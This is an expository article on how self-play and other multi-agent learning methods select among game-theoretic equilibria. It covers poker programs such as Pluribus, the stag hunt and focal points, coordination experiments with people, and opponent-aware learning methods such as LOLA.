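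It found close matches, with an average $\delta$ of 0.009 and $\gamma$ of 0.004, which limits vulnerability to about 0.026. MacQueen and Wright also measured vulnerability directly by playing out every combination of the policies in each group. The theoretical limit was always above the measured value, by a factor of 2.51 on average. *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen, 2023), the thesis behind this work, reports an even closer match for three-player Kuhn poker, with an average $\delta$ of 0.0037 and $\gamma$ of 0.00015.

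The Leduc runs also came very close to a Nash equilibrium, although no theorem guarantees this. In each run, no player could gain more than 0.013 by switching policy. In earlier work by Abou Risk and Szafron, a player could still gain 0.130, and researchers had concluded that this kind of training didn't find equilibria in the game.

A toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative game, gave the opposite result. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals. The other two players score only if both choose the action that fits the hand. Some of 30 training runs learned one meaning for each signal and some learned the reverse, and vulnerability was about 1, the whole value of the game. The search program's best match had a $\delta$ of 0.5, with every payoff set to 0.5. This shows only that the game doesn't split into competing pairs.

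The Leduc result has two limits. All the opponents came from the same training method, so the measured vulnerability doesn't cover play against people or programs built to exploit a weakness. The trained policies were also fairly similar. On a scale from 0 (the same distribution of hands played out) to 1 (no overlap), the two most different sets of policies in a group were typically 0.22 apart. The group with the most variety also had the highest vulnerability, so part of the safety may have come from the training runs producing similar policies.

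### Why did Pluribus win?

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They computed its basic policy by self-play, using a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, the family of methods that includes CFR+. Training started from random play, used no human games, and took eight days on a single server. During a hand, Pluribus also searches for a better policy for the situation it is in. Brown and Sandholm say that none of this guarantees that Pluribus reaches an equilibrium with six players, or that it would do well if it did.

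Pluribus played against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In one experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies.

| | Hands | Pluribus's average win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
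| **Five professionals, one Pluribus** | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| **One professional, five copies of Pluribus** | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

The big blind is a forced bet, here \$100, so Pluribus won about \$4.80 per hand in the first experiment. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high rate against players of that quality. The margin of error is wide, even though they used a method that removes much of the luck from the scores. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents, it would still have done at least this well about 3 times in 100.

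The experiment with five professionals is the better test of self-play, because Pluribus won against a table of players it had never trained with. In the other experiment, each copy of Pluribus played with four other copies and one human, which is close to the conditions it trained in.

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good poker players, whether professionals or programs, keep to a part of the game that is close to a stable constant-sum polymatrix game. If so, self-play is safe there for much the same reason as in chess. Poker's rules make this plausible, because folding often leaves two players competing for the pot, and players have no partner whose signals they need to understand. The results from Kuhn and Leduc poker fit the conjecture. But six-player hold'em is far too large for anyone to compute $\delta$ and $\gamma$ in the same way, and nobody has measured how close professionals'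 play comes to such a game.

Ge and colleagues suggest another reason self-play might work at a poker table. Training against copies assumes that all opponents follow the same policy, which isn't true of any particular five people. But if a program meets opponents drawn at random from a large pool, its average result is nearly the same as against copies of one average player. With payoffs between $-1$ and 1, the difference is at most $2(n-2)^2/N$, where $n$ is the number of players at the table and $N$ is the number in the pool.

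This can't explain much of Pluribus's success. With six players at the table and 13 in the pool, the limit is about 2.5, which is more than the full range of payoffs. Under the rules of the experiment, a player can win at most 500 big blinds in a hand, and Pluribus's edge was about a ten-thousandth of that. The pool would need more than 300,000 players for the limit to be smaller than that edge. Besides, the average opponent might still play very differently from Pluribus.

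The search may also have helped. When Pluribus looks ahead, each player can choose among four ways of continuing: the policy from training, and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. This gives some protection against opponents who play differently from its copies. Brown and Sandholm didn't measure how much each part of the design contributed, because more matches against professionals would have cost too much.

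Similar work had succeeded before Pluribus. *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) applied counterfactual regret minimization to three-player hold'em without a guarantee, and according to Szafron and colleagues, the resulting programs won three-player events at the annual computer poker competition. Their opponents were other programs, so the wins are little evidence of how they would do against people, but they make it less likely that Pluribus was just lucky.

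The matches didn't test Pluribus against opponents who colluded. Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude, as the rules of poker require. The copies of Pluribus couldn't collude on purpose either, since they didn't know who they were playing and never adapted. In Offense-Defense, the full loss of $2\beta$ came from two players acting together against the third. We don't know how much Pluribus would lose to two professionals who secretly worked as a team.

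## How do players settle on one equilibrium among several?

Two drivers on an unmarked road need to agree on an equilibrium, though poker players may not need to. Nash's theorem guarantees that the drivers' game has an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine whether they should choose left or right. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Some have tried to solve it from the payoffs alone, while others look to what players have in common outside the game or to what happened the last time they played.

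### The better equilibrium or the safer one

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to use a game's payoffs to select among its equilibria. Two of their ideas are still widely used, but they can conflict, as in the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

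| | Second hunter chooses stag | Second hunter chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter chooses stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter chooses hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, meaning every player earns more in it than in the hare equilibrium.

Now let $q$ be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. Hunting stag earns $4q$ on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is worth choosing only if

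$$4q > 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

A hunter who is 70% sure that the other will hunt the stag should therefore hunt the hare, even though both would be better off hunting the stag together.

Harsanyi and Selten's second idea, risk dominance, takes account of this doubt. It compares how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter would lose 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two hunters' losses, which is hare, with $3 \times 3 = 9$ against $1 \times 1 = 1$ for stag. In a game like this one, with two actions and the same payoffs for both players, a quicker test is to assume that the other hunter is equally likely to choose either action. Stag then averages 2 and hare earns 3, so hare is risk dominant.

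The two criteria sometimes agree. If a hare were worth only 1, stag would be the better choice whenever $q$ was above 1/4, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

Crawford (1991) explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria disagree. Their theory therefore predicts that rational hunters will hunt the stag. The argument is that both can see which equilibrium is better for everyone, so each can expect the other to aim for it. But that expectation is reasonable only if the other hunter shares it, and in this game a hunter does better not to hunt the stag if the chance that the other won't hunt it is even slightly more than one in four.

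Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects an equilibrium in the driving game, because keeping left and keeping right have equal payoffs and equal risk. Harsanyi and Selten's theory then has each player randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats this as the theory's basic flaw, since people often coordinate much better in such games than they would by tossing a coin. The theory can also fail when the two criteria agree. In an experiment reported in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half the participants chose the corresponding action.

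### Would talking help?

The obvious remedy for the hunters is to agree on the stag beforehand. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such an agreement may be worthless, using a variant of the stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Second hunter chooses stag | Second hunter chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter chooses stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunter chooses hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In this version, a hare hunter earns 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 if both hunt hares. A hunter who plans to hunt hare therefore still wants the other to hunt stag, and will promise to hunt stag to persuade them. A hunter who really means to hunt stag will make the same promise, so Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 7/8, so the promise would have to be quite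 convincing to work.

The argument is weaker in the original game, where the hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A cautious hunter there gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested Aumann's conjecture by letting one player send the other a message. When senders chose their message before their action, most pairs reached the better equilibrium. When senders had already chosen their action, the message helped little, so the existence of a better equilibrium isn't enough to make talk work. But talk can work even where Aumann argued it shouldn't, perhaps because people who have just announced a plan tend to follow it.

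### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. The 2005 economics Nobel committee credits his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with turning game theorists' attention from games like chess to the mixture of common and conflicting interests in most human dealings. In the book's best-known experiment, Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

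The payoffs don't favour Grand Central, since two friends who both went to the same street corner in Queens would meet just as well. Schelling called an option like Grand Central a focal point because it stands out from the others and each player expects the other to notice that. This quality is usually called salience, and it depends on who is playing. People who had never heard of Grand Central would need another meeting place.

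Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied games like this, in which every way of matching pays the same. They asked some people to give any answer they liked to questions such as "name a flower", and paid others for giving the same answer as an unseen partner. Those paid to match did so much more often. They didn't always settle on the answer most popular in the first group, which suggests that they were looking for an answer that would also stand out to their partner, rather than giving the first one that came to mind.

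Focal points work best in games where the players don't care which equilibrium they reach. Experimenters have found that labels are a much less reliable guide when the players prefer different equilibria.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a rational player has no reason to choose an option just because it is salient, or conspicuous, unless the player can already assume that others will choose it too. This seems logically right. Salience is then a fact about human psychology. Players can use it if they share it, but no one could deduce it from the payoff table.

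### What counts as a convention?

The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's work to explain how conventions, including those of language, can exist without anybody having agreed to them. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis considers a regular pattern of behaviour $R$ among the members of a population who keep facing the same kind of situation. It is a convention if five conditions hold, here illustrated by keeping left on the road:

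1. Everyone conforms to $R$. All the drivers keep left.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to $R$. Drivers set off in the belief that oncoming cars will keep left.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. No driver is hoping for a collision.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to $R$, provided that at least all but one do. If all the other drivers keep left, I want to keep left, and I also want any remaining driver to do so.
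5. There is an alternative, $R'$, which nobody could follow at the same time as $R$, and everyone would prefer that everyone conform to $R'$ if at least all but one did. Keeping right would do.

These conditions must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of this idea. To see why it might matter, suppose two drivers both know the local rule is to keep left, but the second thinks the first is a tourist who will keep right. The second may then swerve to the right, and they block each other.

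Lewis's fourth condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium, because each player must want the others to keep to their actions as well as having no reason to change their own. Hunting hare in the first stag hunt above doesn't meet this condition, because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others hunt and so has no preference about what they do. The philosopher Seumas Miller used this to object to the fifth condition. If hunting hare can't be a convention, then hunting stag has no conventional alternative, so by Lewis's definition hunting stag can't be a convention either. Yet a community that regularly hunts stag together looks very much as if it has a convention of doing so.

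Other philosophers have loosened different parts of the definition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends on how likely a solution was to emerge and how likely it is to last. This change is probably the most useful for thinking about equilibrium selection, because many real practices have alternatives that would have worked somewhat worse, and a yes-or-no definition handles them badly.

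According to Lewis, people first reach a convention by chance, by agreement or because it is salient. Each time they follow it, it becomes more salient, until everyone expects the others to follow it.

### Players without common labels

In the examples so far, the players have shared names for their options. Both drivers understand "left", and both friends know which building is Grand Central. Crawford calls such labels the language in which players must express any convention that solves their problem, and he compares two traffic games to show how much depends on them. In the first, drivers meet head-on and each must keep left or right, as before. In the second, they meet at a crossing and each must go or stop. Each driver gets 1 if one goes and the other stops, and 0 otherwise.

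Mathematically, these are the same game with one player's actions renamed. But a population of drivers can all adopt the rule "keep left", whereas the rule "go" fails at a crossing if everyone follows it. If nothing distinguishes one driver from the other, the best they can do is have half the population go and half stop, which earns an average of 0.5. A traffic light distinguishes them, so everyone can follow the rule "go on green, stop on red", which earns 1 every time. "Go on red, stop on green" would work equally well.

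In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) asked what players should do if they have the same preferences and no common labels for their actions but can play repeatedly. For example, two people sit in separate rooms, each with the same two discs, one oak and one pine, which they have no shared way of naming or ranking. They score 1 in each round when they press the same disc, and after each round they learn which disc each of them pressed.

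If they miss each other in the first round, a fixed rule won't help, because they will miss again whether both repeat their choice or both switch. They have to choose at random, which gives them an even chance of matching in each round, so they miss once on average before their first success. After that, they have a precedent and can both press the disc that worked.

With three discs, the players' chance of matching in the first round drops to one in three. But if they miss, exactly one disc remains that neither of them pressed. The miss has given them a shared description they didn't have before, "the disc nobody has tried", so both can press that disc in the second round and match for certain. The average number of misses is two thirds, which is lower than with two discs.

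A useful precedent can be worth a lower payoff in the early rounds. Haller and Crawford give examples in which optimal players sometimes choose a dominated action early on in the hope of setting such a precedent. A dominated action is one that does worse in that round than some other action, whatever the partner does.

Whether people learn this way depends on how complicated the task is. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the reasoning the task required and the information players received. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks made optimal learning harder, and players sometimes failed to use the optimal policy even when there was only one.

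The theory also doesn't explain how players know which pattern to continue. After a success, they would score just as well by both switching discs every round as by pressing the successful disc again, though repeating it seems the more obvious way to follow the precedent. Goyal and Janssen examined how far learning by perfectly rational players can ensure coordination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects their criticism with a puzzle about induction, that any run of past events fits many different rules for continuing it. A player can't learn much from a precedent without knowing how the partner will extend it. The economist Robert Sugden concludes that theories of learning still need something like salience, because players must already share a sense of which patterns are natural to continue.

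### Which equilibrium survives mistakes?

Another approach replaces sophisticated reasoning with a large population whose members mostly respond to what others have been doing. Suppose that 100 hunters meet in random pairs, and that in each round everyone chooses the best response to what the population did in the previous round. If more than about 75 of them hunted stag in the first round, they will all hunt stag from then on. If fewer did, they will all hunt hare from then on. The starting point therefore determines which equilibrium the population reaches.

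*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) added continual mistakes, or mutations. In every round, each hunter has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake. Usually the others don't react, and the hunter soon goes back to doing what they do. But occasionally, enough hunters make a mistake in the same round to move the whole population to the other equilibrium.

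The number of mistakes this takes is very different in the two directions:

- If everyone is hunting stag, about 25 hunters must switch to hare by mistake before hare becomes the best response for the rest.
- If everyone is hunting hare, about 75 must switch to stag by mistake.

Suppose hunters make mistakes one time in ten. The probability of exactly 25 mistakes among 100 hunters is then $9^{50}$, a 48-digit number, times the probability of exactly 75. So the population leaves the stag equilibrium far more easily than it returns. As the mistake rate $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the share of time the population spends hunting hare approaches 100%. An equilibrium whose share of the time stays above zero in this limit is called stochastically stable.

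This also explains the connection with risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best response to an even split. It is therefore the best response to more than half of the possible mixtures, so more than half of the population must make a mistake to dislodge it. Fewer mistakes are enough to dislodge the other equilibrium. The payoffs in the stag equilibrium matter only because they affect the threshold of 3/4.

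H. Peyton Young reached a similar result in the same year with players who know even less. In Young's model, each player sees only some of what others did in the past, chooses the best response to that and occasionally makes a mistake. The players don't need any common knowledge, and in the long run the population still spends almost all its time in one equilibrium.

These theorems give a clear prediction that doesn't depend on where the population began, but they have limits. In the driving game, switching sides takes about 50 mistakes in either direction, so the theorems favour neither side, and in the long run the population spends half its time on each. It may also take a very long time for the prediction to hold. If 100 stag hunters each make a mistake once in a hundred rounds, 25 of them will do so together about once in $10^{27}$ rounds. Until then, the population stays at the equilibrium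 it has already reached.

The result also assumes that people make mistakes equally often in both equilibria. If contented stag hunters make a mistake only once in a thousand rounds, while hungry hare hunters make one noticeably more often than once in ten, 75 mistakes among the hare hunters are likelier than 25 among the stag hunters. The stag equilibrium then prevails in the long run. So the prediction depends on how people make mistakes, which the payoffs don't determine.

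### What do people do?

The best-known experiments on this question come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their game is a stag hunt with more players and more choices. Each person in a group picks an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In dollars, the payoff is

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

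Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because raising effort alone costs money and achieves nothing, while lowering it reduces everyone's earnings. If everyone chooses 7, each earns \$1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns \$0.70. But a person who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only \$0.10. Payoff dominance selects 7 for a group of any size.

The researchers ran the game with groups of 14 to 16 students and announced the lowest effort after each round. Some groups then played a version in which effort was free, then the original game again, and finally the original game in pairs. Crawford summarises the outcomes.

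| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **14–16 people** | \$0.10 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| **14–16 people** | none | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| **14–16 people, cost restored** | \$0.10 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| **Pairs, new partner each round** | \$0.10 | no clear trend |
| **Pairs, same partner throughout** | \$0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

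The large groups failed because players weren't confident that everyone else would choose 7. They understood the game, since nearly everybody chose 7 when effort was free and choosing it carried no risk. They also had no conflict of interest, because everyone wanted the group to reach 7.

A simplified example shows why group size matters so much. Suppose people can choose only 1 or 7. Choosing 7 earns \$1.30 if everyone else does too and \$0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always earns \$0.70. So 7 is the better choice if the chance that *all* the others choose it is above 50%. With one partner, that partner must choose 7 with a probability above 50%. With 14 others choosing independently, each must do so with a probability above 95%. If nine in ten people choose 7, it is therefore the better choice in a pair but not in a group of 15.

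A player with a fixed partner could choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to show the partner what was possible, much as Haller and Crawford's players accept losses to set a precedent. No one-shot theory describes this advantage. Most of the fixed pairs reached 7, even though they had taken part in the large groups that collapsed to effort 1, sometimes only minutes earlier. People whose partner changed every round had the same payoffs and group size but could not build a history with anyone, and they showed no clear trend towards 7.

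The theories of mistakes also predict the large-group results. When everyone plays in a single group, one person choosing 1 makes 1 the best response for everyone else, while moving from the bottom equilibrium to the top one requires everyone to switch at once. But the groups reached effort 1 within ten rounds, much too fast for rare mistakes to be the cause. Players' first choices varied widely, and everyone then adjusted to the lowest.

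In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), the payoff depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Players earned more when the median was high and lost money for choosing an effort far from it. Groups of nine generally did not work their way up to 7, even though one careless player could no longer ruin the result. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, every group settled within five or ten rounds at the equilibrium determined by its first median, which varied considerably between versions of the game. In a version where all seven equilibria paid the same, the players seem to have used the numbers on the choices to coordinate.

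So the payoffs alone often don't determine which equilibrium people reach. The players in the median game all knew that 7 was best for everyone, but the chance result of the first round still determined where they ended up. An observer would have needed to know their history, the labels they shared and what they expected of each other to predict the result. None of this appears in the rules of the game, which are all that a program has when it begins self-play.

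## Which equilibrium does self-play reach when interests partly conflict?

A program that starts to learn the stag hunt by self-play has a starting policy, usually a random one, but no history with its partner. In a game with several equilibria, that policy can determine whether training ends at an equilibrium that is worse for both players, or with no cooperation at all. Even when the copies do cooperate, they may have learned a way of sharing the gains that is incompatible with the one another laboratory's program has learned.

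### A worse equilibrium

In the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with probability above 3/4. Suppose a program and its copy both start out hunting stag with probability $p$. Training raises $p$ until both always hunt stag if it starts above 3/4, and lowers it until both always hunt hare if it starts below 3/4. Researchers call the set of starting policies that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction. If all starting values of $p$ are equally likely, only a quarter of starts are in the stag equilibrium's basin.

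The odds are worse for two learners that start with different probabilities, $x$ and $y$. Many programs learn by policy gradient, which means repeatedly changing the policy a little in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest. The first learner's average payoff is $4xy + 3(1-x)$, so $x$ changes at a rate of $4y-3$, and by the same reasoning $y$ changes at a rate of $4x-3$. Adding the two rates gives

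$$\text{rate of change of } (x+y) = 4(x+y) - 6.$$

The sum grows if it is above 1.5 and shrinks if it is below, and only an eighth of all starting pairs have a sum above 1.5.

A penalty for hunting stag alone makes the stag basin smaller still. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied a version in which two stag hunters earn 4 each, a hare hunter earns 3 beside a stag hunter and 1 beside another hare hunter, and a lone stag hunter loses up to 100. At a loss of 100, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it with a probability above 101/102. If both learners start below that threshold, both move towards hare, so the chance of reaching stag from random starts is at most

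$$1 - \left(\tfrac{101}{102}\right)^2 \approx 0.02.$$

Tang and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, ten times on each of four versions of the stag hunt. It rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

Their remedy is reward randomisation, which trains policies on altered versions of the game:

1. Draw many new sets of payoffs at random and leave the other rules alone.
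2. Train a pair of policies on each altered game.
3. Score every pair with the original payoffs and keep the best.
4. Train that pair a little longer on the original game, since it may not be an equilibrium there.

In a quarter of randomly altered stag hunts, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. In another quarter, matching on either action is an equilibrium, and by symmetry the learners reach stag in half of those games. Each draw therefore leads the learners to stag about three times in eight, regardless of the original penalty, and the chance that ten draws all fail is less than 1%.

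The method also worked in larger games. In Monster-Hunt, two players move around a small grid with two apples and a monster. An apple is worth 2 points, a player who meets the monster alone loses 2, and catching it together earns each player 5. Ordinary policy gradient reached only a low score, even with exploration bonuses or shared rewards. Reward randomisation, with the extra training at the end, found the best strategy, in which the players meet and then approach the monster side by side.

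In a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells, the method earned an average of 8.9, while a population of ordinary policy-gradient learners earned 3.3. In one strategy it discovered, the players took turns letting the other eat part of them. This worked because the eater scored points and the player being eaten lost none.

These scores come from self-play, and a program that reaches a better equilibrium with copies of itself can do worse with an unfamiliar partner. A program that has learned to hunt stag earns 0 with a partner that has learned to hunt hare through ordinary self-play, but would have earned 3 by hunting hare too. Tang and colleagues therefore used the policies from the altered games as a varied set of training partners for a new agent, which had to infer how to play from its partner's behaviour. In tests with partners it hadn't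 trained with, the agent averaged 20.9 joint catches per game with a cooperative monster hunter. With a partner that pursued only apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and mostly ate apples itself.

In Agar.io, the partner switched from cooperative to competitive halfway through a game. The agent then averaged 0.7 in the second half, close to the 0.8 of a competitive specialist. After the opposite switch it earned 2.5, against 3.6 for a cooperative specialist. So variety in training helps with unfamiliar partners, but the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, and in Monster-Hunt they played the same four broad strategies. The approach also needs a game long enough for the agent to work out what its partner is doing, so it can't help two people who hunt together only once.

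Training on many different games gives a more predictable result. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained two neural networks on about a billion random games with two actions per player, almost never repeating a game, and did the same for games with three actions. In 99% of the two-action games with several equilibria, the networks chose the risk-dominant one, which in the stag hunt is both players hunting hare. They nearly always did so even when another equilibrium was better for both players. In three-action games, they chose the risk-dominant equilibrium 76% of the time. They probably favor it because each network's choices are close to random early in training, and the risk-dominant action is the best response to an opponent that plays every action equally often.

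Condorelli and Furlan found little difference between networks trained from different random starts. Separately trained networks should therefore coordinate well with each other in most two-action games, although in a stag hunt they would often coordinate on hare. They would still fail to coordinate reliably in the driving game, because the networks mix their actions when a game is that symmetrical.

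Networks can learn to prefer the better equilibrium and then quickly lose that preference with further training. In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) first trained networks on two million stag hunts, until they chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in 99.5% of test cases. Training on random games then reduced this to zero almost at once. However, these networks were much less accurate than Condorelli and Furlan's. In a typical random game, one of the players could still gain 14% of the payoff range by switching, compared with about 0.1% in the earlier work. More accurate networks might keep more of the preference.

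### Mutual defection

In the stag hunt, a learner that is confident of its partner does best to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma removes even that incentive.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 more by defecting, and the partner earns 3 less. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

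Now suppose the same two players play another round with probability $\gamma$ after each one. One policy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A single defection against it gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium whenever $3\gamma \ge 1$, and they cooperate throughout.

Independent learners rarely find this equilibrium. Suppose the partner reacts only to the learner's last move, and let $r$ be how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating costs the learner 1 now and gains it $3\gamma r$ on average in the next round, so it pays only if

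$$r > \frac{1}{3\gamma}.$$

In a long game, $r$ must be above about one third. A random policy is as likely to react the wrong way as the right way, and if each policy's two probabilities start at random, both learners react strongly enough only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one learner does better by defecting more often, which can remove the other's reason to cooperate. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone.

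Ordinary policy gradient makes this worse because each learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. A learner that punishes defection may teach its partner to cooperate later, but the update gives it no credit for this. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a method from 2018, adds that credit. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give the first player's update, which in slightly tidied notation is

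$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left[\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right]^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define the policies of the learner and its partner, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their average payoffs, $\delta$ is the size of the learner's own step, and $\eta$ is the size of the step it expects its partner to take. The first two terms are ordinary policy gradient. The last term accounts for both how a change in $\theta_1$ would alter the partner's next learning step and how much that would be worth to the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, reacting more strongly to the partner's moves gives the partner more reason to cooperate. The partner's next update then moves it towards cooperating, which is worth 3 to the learner each time.

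Meta-MAPG (2021), one of several refinements of LOLA, looks several learning steps ahead and adds two corrections to policy gradient, one for the learner's effect on its own later updates and one for its effect on its partner's. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues tested whether these corrections make learners more likely to enter the basin of a good equilibrium. They ran each combination of corrections from the same 100 random starts.

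| Method | Runs that reached cooperation in the stag hunt | Runs that reached cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy gradient** | 27% | 8% |
| **With the correction for own learning** | 27% | 8% |
| **With the correction for the partner's learning** | 42% | 32% |
| **With both (Meta-MAPG)** | 42% | 37% |

The correction for the partner's learning produced the whole gain in the stag hunt and most or all of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the theory. At an equilibrium no player can improve alone, so the correction for the learner's own updates disappears there, while the correction for the partner's learning can remain. On a grid of 441 starting points for the stag hunt, the starts that led to stag under Meta-MAPG but not under policy gradient lay mostly along the edge of the stag basin. Every start that led to stag under policy gradient also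 did so under Meta-MAPG.

But a permanent correction also moves the point where learning stops, which may then not be exactly an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore switch the correction off once the learners are inside the right basin. They prove that ordinary policy gradient then leads to the equilibrium, provided the learners have entered the basin and stay there. In the stag hunt, switching the correction off made no measurable difference to the success rate, which was 42.5% with the switch and 41.25% without it.

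The gains in these small games are real, but even Meta-MAPG failed in nearly two thirds of the prisoner's dilemma runs. The evidence is much weaker with neural networks. In a kitchen game where two cooks on opposite sides of a counter must pass each other ingredients, most runs of every method scored nothing. Correcting for the partner's learning gave the highest average score, but almost all of that average came from one run in 25. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method tested ended in mutual defection.

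LOLA improves a learner's prospects by influencing how its partner learns, so this approach can't work on a stranger that has stopped learning. The policies LOLA produces may still be useful with strangers. When Stastny and colleagues paired LOLA policies from separate runs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the pairs cooperated. Reciprocity works with any partner that reciprocates, and the game has only one outcome that both players would naturally regard as cooperation. However, those partners had all learned by LOLA, so the test doesn't cover partners trained in another way.

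### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Many games have more than one cooperative outcome, and the players disagree about which is best. The standard example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Here is a lopsided version.

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
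| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria, and neither can be improved for one player without making the other worse off. Stastny and colleagues call games like this bargaining problems. To choose between the outcomes, one might use a welfare function, which is a rule for scoring an outcome by everyone's payoffs. Three well-known ones give three different answers:

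- The utilitarian rule adds the payoffs and chooses Bach, with 5 against 4.
- The egalitarian rule looks at the lower payoff and chooses Stravinsky, with 2 against 1.
- The Nash rule multiplies the payoffs. Each concert scores 4, but tossing a coin that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which scores 4.5.

All three rules are impartial, since none depends on which player is which. But if one company trains its program on the utilitarian rule and another uses the egalitarian rule, the programs will go to different concerts and earn nothing. This happens even without selfishness. If the first player's program is egalitarian and the second player's is utilitarian, each goes to the concert that is worse for itself, and both earn 0.

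Stastny and colleagues compared LOLA, which has no explicit fairness criterion, with a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a separate policy for punishing a partner that departs from it. Some of the tit-for-tat agents used the utilitarian welfare function, and others used one that also subtracts a penalty for inequality. In each game, an outcome got full marks if it was best by any of the welfare functions in use, so the score didn't favour one idea of fairness over another.

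In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, a similar dilemma on a grid, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. They did worse in two bargaining games, a repeated, asymmetric battle of the sexes and a new version of the Coin Game in which picking up certain coins together gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents settled on different outcomes in different runs, so they did well when playing copies of themselves but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

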